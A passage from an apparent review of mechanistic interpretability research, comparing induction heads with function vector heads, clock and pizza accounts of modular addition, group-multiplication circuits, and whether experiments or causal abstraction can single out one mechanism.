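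The "pattern blocked" column gives results for heads that still ran but could not attend from a token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy usually fell about as much as when the heads were ablated entirely, and in InternLM2 it fell further. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads contribute through induction.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Each label follows a colon, so at the final colon, where the model has to answer, the block stops these heads from attending to any label. Function vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples. If some of the blocked heads carried a function vector, the block would have disabled that too. The experiment shows that the heads have to attend to the labels, but not whether they copy them or use them to identify the task.

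### Whether overlap explains the conflict

Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these to overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. In the models they tested, removing induction heads also lowered few-shot accuracy, but not when they kept the heads that belong to both groups. Crosbie and Shutova did not account for these shared heads.

Overlap may be part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it. If Llama 3 resembles the models in the later study, at most one or two of the ten heads in the 1 per cent ablation were also among the top function vector heads. Those would have to account for most of the drop from 91.3 to 59.7 per cent. This is possible, since a few heads can matter a great deal, but neither study computed function vector scores for Llama 3 or InternLM2.

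The kind of task may matter as much. Crosbie and Shutova used tasks in which the right answer is always a label already in the prompt, so a head that copies labels can help. Many of the tasks in the later study, such as antonyms and capital cities, require a word that isn't in the prompt.

Even with labels, literal induction can't choose between "Foo" and "Bar", because the final colon matches every earlier colon and the examples use both labels equally often. To choose, a head has to attend to labels whose examples resemble the new one. If the ablated heads do this, they perform the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. A direct test would repeat these label tasks with the top function vector heads left in place.

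### Heads that change type during training

Induction heads might have helped to produce function vector heads, even if function vector heads matter more in a finished model. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head at eight points during the training of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, and their scores rose until the end of training.

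Many heads that finished as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, some as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why the induction scores of some function vector heads fall during training. The first is that these heads begin with induction, which training replaces once a better mechanism is available. The second is that they perform several functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first, since removing function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly impairs learning from examples in the prompt. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not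 every such head needs to begin with induction.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before the function vector scores rose. Mature function vector heads therefore can't have produced that early improvement, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. The timing is approximate because there were only eight checkpoints.

The order in which the two types of head appear does not show that one depends on the other, because induction may be quicker to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal copying task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. The paper does not cover what induction heads later become.

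### Training a model to do more induction

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether models trained to form stronger induction heads learn better from examples, as they should if induction heads were the main limit on few-shot learning. They used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, they added a snippet before half of the natural examples, and they reduced this share steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

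The repeated snippets strengthened the induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average score over 14 standard benchmarks was 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without them. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a separate set of simple tasks, several of which resemble those used to find function vectors.

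The benchmark averages are weak evidence either way. The scores are low and the tests include many multiple-choice questions, so a benefit from any method would be hard to detect. The snippets also replaced some natural text, so a loss elsewhere could have offset a gain from better induction.

In every version of the model, ablating the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot performance more than ablating random heads. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, even though their induction heads were less active. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can show more of a mechanism without depending on it more. They did not exclude heads that also carry function vectors, so some of the drop may have come from removing those heads.

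### A circuit that matches examples by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined the kind of task on which the earlier studies disagree most, labelling sentences with arbitrary words. In one of their prompts, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" has the label "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" has the label "foo". After more such examples, the model has to label "I would not go back to that place". They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and describe the main steps as follows:

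1. At each label, about 20 heads in the middle layers record the class of the sentence before it, here good or bad.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose recorded class matches, and copy them.

In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt. Patching only the values (what the heads copy) at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class lowered the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one by 2.87, and patching only the keys (which guide where the heads attend) at the label positions reproduced 2.35 of that drop. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the logit difference by only 0.08. The model therefore seems to store the class and the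 label separately at each label position.

Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match on a class instead of a word. Their results are the best evidence so far for the fuzzy induction described in 2022, though they cover only short sentences with two classes.

To test whether the named heads are enough, they kept 79 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of the others at the last position. They report that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the logit difference. By their figures for resample ablation, the heads keep about 59 per cent when the labels are rare words (0.67 of 1.14) and 49 per cent when they are labels such as "foo" (0.27 of 0.55). Random sets of about the same size gave logit differences of 0.16 and −0.10.

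The test does not cover the whole circuit, because all the other positions ran as normal and the labels already held the class information when the test began. The results also depended heavily on the choice of replacement. When Gao and Gao tested an initial set of 67 of these heads using average outputs from ordinary text as replacements, the set did no better than a random one of the same size. When they added 110 heads to the 79 and took the replacements from matching prompts, the circuit outperformed the full model, apparently because many of the late heads that were still excluded work against the label the model saw most recently.

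The readers differ from the heads that a standard induction score identifies. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating the 16 heads with the highest induction scores raised the logit difference by about 1, whereas Crosbie and Shutova had found that ablating such heads in a larger Llama model lowered accuracy. In the smaller model, those heads seem to keep some of the readers from attending to the labels. A score based on random tokens therefore doesn't reliably identify the heads that perform induction on meaning. This limits both earlier ablation studies, which used such scores to choose their induction heads.

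The circuit also resembles function vectors, but less closely than Gao and Gao suggest. Two heads in Qwen3-4B write a signal that carries 40 per cent of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. Gao and Gao call this signal the same kind of object as a function vector, but it represents the class of one particular sentence, so it has to change with the question, while a function vector represents the task and can stay the same for every question.

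### A rival, a precursor or a supplier

Induction heads and function vector heads are competing explanations only if one mechanism has to account for everything that researchers call in-context learning. The evidence favors induction heads for predicting names and phrases that recur later in a text, and function vector heads for producing answers that the prompt does not contain, especially in models with more than a billion parameters. Tasks with arbitrary labels fall in between. On those tasks, the readers in Gao and Gao's circuit do something close to induction.

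If induction heads supply information to function vector heads in a trained model, removing the induction heads should lower few-shot accuracy even when the function vector heads remain. In the larger models Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the removed ones, could hide some of the dependence, but Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20 per cent of all heads at once, which leaves fewer heads to compensate. Literal induction heads are therefore probably not an important source of information for function vector heads on those tasks.

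The precursor account fits the training records best. It also agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that in another model family, OLMo-2, copying a repeated label appeared first and matching by class appeared last. Still, all of this evidence is about timing. Sabry and Belz's results count against the simplest version of the account, in which more induction early in training leads to better few-shot learning later, although their models may have been too small to show this effect. Yin and Steinhardt propose a proper test of the account, which is to remove induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

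## Rival accounts of how networks add

Disputes over large models are hard to settle because nobody knows in advance what method a model should learn. Some researchers therefore study small networks trained on one mathematical task. A common task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work this way, with a modulus of 12. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against every pair.

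### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. It memorised those examples quickly but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. From the trained weights, they reconstructed a method that later researchers named the clock. Modulo 12, it computes 5 + 9 as follows:

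1. Place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, so that 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°.
2. Add the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Read off the number at 60°, which is 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adds angles by multiplying these:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In general, each step around the circle is an angle w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The score for a possible answer c is

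cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 for the right answer. In the example, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is close enough to be a problem. The trained network used five frequencies and added their scores. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent.

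### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in similar networks trained with a modulus of 59. It starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 + 9 modulo 12:

1. Place 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°.
2. Average the two points. The result is a vector of length 0.5 pointing to 210°.
3. Double the angle to get 420°, or 60°, which is again 2.

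The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages in opposite directions. The average for 1 + 1 points to 30°, for example, and doubling that also gives 60°. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, while the clock has to multiply its inputs. Its score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the length of the average. For 3 + 9 it is zero, because the points at 90° and 270° are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle. The same happens for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, so a single pizza can't distinguish these sums. The clock can, because it adds the angles. For 3 + 9, 90° + 270° is 360°, which correctly gives 0.

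The network therefore needs several frequencies. With a modulus of 12, even that is not quite enough, because every odd frequency puts 3 and 9 opposite each other, while the even frequencies put them at the same point but give the answers 0 and 6 the same score. A prime modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, and pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's input vectors, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

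The network also had "accompanying" circles, which turn twice as fast and contribute the score

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

This favours the right answer when the original points are more than a quarter-turn apart. For 3 + 9 modulo 12, it gives the answer 0 a value of 1 and the answer 6 a value of −1, which breaks the tie. But removing these circles from the trained network reduced accuracy only to 99.7 per cent.

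### Which networks use which method

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. In a pizza network, the score responds in the same way to both because the network averages them first. In a clock network, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The average similarity was 99.4 per cent in their typical pizza network and 33.4 per cent in their typical clock network.

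Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. It is the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the pizza, whose score depends on the length of the average, and 0.85 for the clock.

To find out what produces each method, they varied the "attention rate", a setting that mixes the network's learned attention with constant attention to both numbers. Networks usually learned clocks at high rates and pizzas at low ones. Wider networks needed a higher rate before they usually learned clocks, and one very wide network learned a pizza even with ordinary attention. The shift from pizzas to clocks was gradual, so some networks may use a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

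These two methods do not cover every network. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was 12 per cent or less for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other arrangements unexplained.

### How an MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues showed, mainly by checking its outputs, that the MLP in a pizza network doubles the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP's neurons do this. Each neuron responds most strongly when the average points in a particular direction φ, and its output most favours the answer at 2φ. For 5 + 9, neurons with φ = 210° respond most strongly and favour the answer at 60°. Neurons at 180° and 240° respond a little less and favour answers on either side of 60°, so their effects balance.

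With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum of their contributions would be an integral. Up to the length of the average, it equals

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over the full circle. The sign of φ is reversed here, which makes no difference to the result. A real MLP approximates the integral with a finite number of neurons, as one approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. In the main network, the approximation error was 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error without running every sum, but the limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent.

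In 100 of the 151 trained networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. The approximation error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks. The explanation therefore applies widely, but not to every network.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted the pizza network's scores better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds the same correction as the accompanying circles. If that correction had half the weight of the pizza score, for example, the factor that depends on the distance between the inputs would vary only between 0.5 and 0.75, instead of between 0 and 1.

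This weakens one part of the evidence for the original clock. A close fit to the clock formula, such as the 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported, cannot by itself show that a network multiplies its inputs. Establishing that requires measurements inside the network.

### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, the ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group called S₅. Multiplying two permutations means performing one after the other, and the network has to predict the result.

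Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose permutations using representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab. The clock, proposed in a paper that Chan and Nanda also co-wrote, is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

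In the main network, scores from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons almost exactly. Removing the larger representation's product from those neurons raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55. Different training runs learned different representations, so the researchers concluded that networks use the same general method but differ in the details.

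Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 1.

One of their example neurons tests for exactly this property. Suppose that the permutation performed first moves the object in place 5 to place i, and that the other moves the object in place j to place 1. The product moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2j from the second, which add up to

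2(i − j)

This is zero exactly when the product has the property. A neuron passes on only positive values, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where i is smaller than j. Activity in either neuron is evidence that the product lacks the property. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identify every permutation of five objects.

The two accounts are closer than they look, even though this description includes no matrix multiplication. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that the matrices in such a representation can rearrange a small set of vectors. For one of the main representations of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that measures where one of the vectors ends up can take only five values, which is why Stander and colleagues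 saw cosets. Its weights also come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

On the unified account, the score for answer z, given inputs x and y, is a sum over all pairs of vectors b and b′ from the set:

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

Here a is a fixed vector. For the right answer, z = xy and the matrix in the middle is the identity. The penalty would then be largest for pairs in which b and b′ are the same vector, but the second factor is zero for those pairs. The right answer therefore tends to receive the smallest penalty.

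Researchers can recover ρ(ab) from the neurons, so the neurons contain information about the product, but this does not show that the network computed the product by multiplying two matrices.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wrote a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee without making it false. The program ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the S₅ networks.

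Wu and colleagues could not get useful guarantees from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that their account contains more of the mechanism, although someone else might find a better proof from the earlier explanations. For the other 55 per cent of networks, the weaker guarantees could mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof was looser than necessary.

### What "the same algorithm" means

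McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

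The approximate version replaces exact remainders with groups of neighbours on a circle. In the sum 5 + 9 modulo 12, frequency 1 might narrow the answer down to 2 and its neighbours, 1 and 3. At frequency 5, each step is 150°, which puts 7 and 9 next to 2, so only 2 belongs to both groups. A trained network uses graded weights rather than strict groups, giving more weight to closer numbers and adding the results across frequencies.

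The theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. If the network picks m frequencies at random and n is the modulus, the right answer beats every other by more than half of its own score, with a probability of at least one half, when

m > 2 ln n / (ln 2π − 1)

The formula gives 10 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and only 16 for a modulus ten times as large. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five, so the formula gives a safe number, not the minimum. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in several kinds of trained networks.

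They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points. Two programs can both perform breadth-first search while storing the points differently. In this sense, clocks and pizzas are the same because both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer and then combine the results. But clocks and pizzas compute different intermediate values. If a researcher removes all but one circle, a pizza, unlike a clock, fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on that circle.

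The abstract description is also easy to satisfy, because McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron that follows a single wave of the right form responds to a group of neighbours. The more informative claims are that training produces such neurons in many architectures and that the number of frequencies grows slowly.

Other work supports a broad role for waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also adds with periodic features and trigonometric identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that in networks that multiply modulo a prime, only a few frequencies appear when the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so a network can find 2 × 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. These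 networks had seemed to use a less tidy method with nearly every frequency, which the paper attributes to the wrong ordering of the numbers.

### Addition in large language models

Large language models learn ordinary addition from text, and two groups have given apparently conflicting accounts of how they do it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several models to a small set of MLP neurons. Many of these neurons follow simple rules, such as responding when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Ablating the neurons whose rules applied to a problem impaired performance on that problem more than ablating other important neurons did. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", much like the local rules proposed for Othello-GPT, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

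Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Tegmark also co-wrote the clock and pizza paper. The two researchers found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. Patching experiments showed that the models use this representation when they add. They propose that the models use a clock-like method to combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the answer.

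The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. A helix for the answer shows what the model computed, but a pizza-like method could also produce that helix. To tell the two methods apart, researchers would need measurements like those Zhong and colleagues used on small networks.

The helix and the local rules can both be real, because a neuron that reads a circle can look like a rule. Suppose that a neuron computes

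ReLU[cos(36°(s − 5)) − 0.9]

where s is the sum. The cosine is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron responds only to sums ending in 5. Another neuron could read the circle with period 100 and respond only to sums from 59 to 67 or from 159 to 167. For 27 + 38, the two rules leave 65 and 165, and the size of the numbers rules out 165.

The groups still disagree about whether the rules together form a general method. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in their network also looks like a local rule when examined alone, yet together the neurons approximate an exact formula. A language model with rule-like neurons could therefore still use a systematic method. If it does, the neurons' preferred positions should cover each circle fairly evenly, and their output weights should be related in a predictable way. If it relies on a looser collection of rules, the coverage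 should have gaps, and the model's mistakes should cluster around them.

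## Whether experiments can single out one mechanism

The disputes over how networks add rest on the assumption that better measurements would eventually support one account over the others. That is true only if the tests researchers use can rule out every explanation except one. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests.

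In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether experiments can single out one mechanism. They trained networks small enough that they could list and test every circuit.

### Two circuits for exclusive-or

One of their tasks was exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Two simple circuits can compute it:

- Circuit 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
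- Circuit 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Circuit 1 output | A, not B | B, not A | Circuit 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits always produce the same outputs, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone. Their intermediate values differ, so the researcher might hope to find out which circuit a network uses by looking inside it.

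Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched it in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for every part of the network that computes exclusive-or by itself, then listed the logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A neuron passed if replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another always gave the output the formula predicts.

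The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 possible readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas, and both passed, with 159 ways of assigning their intermediate values to neurons.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. In a second network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, the 59 perfect circuits had 114,230 readings. Two of these readings are of the same circuit and differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, which is fed by neurons r and s. One reading is "not r" and the other is "s and not r". They disagree only when r and s are both 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs.

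In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed. Two of them are

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Both are circuit 1, with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values. The other two formulas also match each other after such a swap and only add a redundant second check of "A or B". None of the four uses "A, not B", so the test ruled out circuit 2, which should have been among the candidates. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about location, since either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

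### Larger networks and stricter criteria

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

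Some changes to training reduced the ambiguity. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the benefit levelled off after four gates. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of formulas that passed. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

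Choosing the sparsest circuit also left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. They did not test whether these stricter criteria would be enough to single out one explanation. The second criterion resembles the completeness test for the IOI circuit, which would at least rule out some circuits that omit a backup component.

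Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its interchangeable Pythia circuits as a sign that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale, by contrast, found that the differing IOI circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which is more worrying because it matters which one is chosen. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

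### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm-first search is a simple case of causal abstraction, which matches the variables of an algorithm to parts of a network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

A variable need not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers can first transform the activation h with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, and let some of the resulting numbers stand for the variable. To change the variable, they replace those numbers with their values from another input and transform the result back:

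h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen numbers replaced)

Researchers then measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over dormant directions, uses a linear φ, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that satisfies these assumptions:

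1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text strings can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and output an activation that gives the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, whatever method the network uses.

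The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but does not guarantee that researchers can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task.

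The researchers measured these scores on prompts they had not used to train the maps, so memorising individual prompts cannot explain the scores. But the test prompts had the same structure as the training prompts, and a different wording might have been harder to match.

Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network computes the comparison disappeared.

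If φ is limited to linear maps, a match can therefore fail, but the result depends on the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and a map flexible enough to find it may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. The same risks arise in choosing a probe for Othello-GPT.

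In practice, even the most flexible maps, which were nonlinear, stayed near 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain that input.

### What a finite experiment can certify

A narrower claim can be easier to settle. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims about a mechanism finite experiments can establish, and how many interventions this takes. Let D* be the average evidence that each intervention provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting the claim at or below α, the average number of interventions must be at least

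ln(1/α) / D*

For α = 5 per cent, the numerator is about 3. With an invented D* of 0.001, a researcher would need at least 3,000 interventions. If a mechanism that contradicts the claim would produce exactly the same data, D* is zero and no number of interventions is enough. He and colleagues built two networks whose outputs were indistinguishable at a particular delay. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

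They applied the theory to IOI by asking how many attention heads are enough to switch the model's answer. In pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, they replaced selected heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if replacing its outputs switched the answer in more than 90 per cent of 2,048 pairs.

The table gives results for GPT-2 small and for five models with nearly the same architecture, which differ from one another only in random seed. Success rates are percentages.

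| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6 | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | L8H4, L10H10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | L8H0, L10H7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | L8H7, L10H5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | L8H6, L10H0 |
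| Seed 777 | 99.8 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | L8H7, L9H0 |

He and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads individually and every pair of heads, so the sizes of three and two are exact for these prompts. Only one pair was sufficient in each of the five seed models. The smallest set can therefore be unique when the question is specified this precisely.

All three heads for GPT-2 small are S-inhibition heads, which supports the role Wang and colleagues gave them. The result does not reduce the 26-head circuit to three heads. The swaps affected only the last token, so the duplicate token and induction heads still processed the earlier names, and the name movers could still respond to the new signal.

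The exact circuit sizes also depend on the success-rate threshold. At 95 per cent, GPT-2 small needs four heads, at least among the 14 most influential, and two of the seed models need three. In the seed-21 model, the size at this threshold changed from two to three and back during the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 per cent. A change in circuit size may therefore mean only that a success rate has crossed the threshold.

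Claims near the threshold take many interventions to certify because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold. Certifying that two heads are enough in the seed-81 model took a median of 391 interventions, while certifying that three are enough in GPT-2 small took 93,916. Picking the set that scores best on a sample is unreliable for such claims. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

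He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and recorded each claim and its expected cost before the final test. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given number of heads was sufficient to switch an answer. The smallest sufficient set for recalling capital cities had two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. These results establish how many heads can switch an answer, but not what the heads compute.

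### Unstated assumptions

Even a reliable measurement is evidence for a particular mechanism only if certain assumptions hold. For example, a researcher who finds that patching a head changes the answer may assume that the patch did not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions and argue that researchers should list them, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

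One person coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including the original IOI paper. For each paper, the coder recorded what kind of causal claim the abstract makes, whether the main text states the assumptions, whether the paper tests them, and whether it treats a score such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim.

None of the ten papers had a section listing its identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three did so in part. The other two clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

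Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as sufficient support.

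The audit is also too harsh on the IOI paper. It says that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although their circuit has 26, and that they never considered parallel pathways. In fact, they described backup heads and used their completeness test to look for missing pathways. Although they did not list their assumptions in one place, they tested an important one.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

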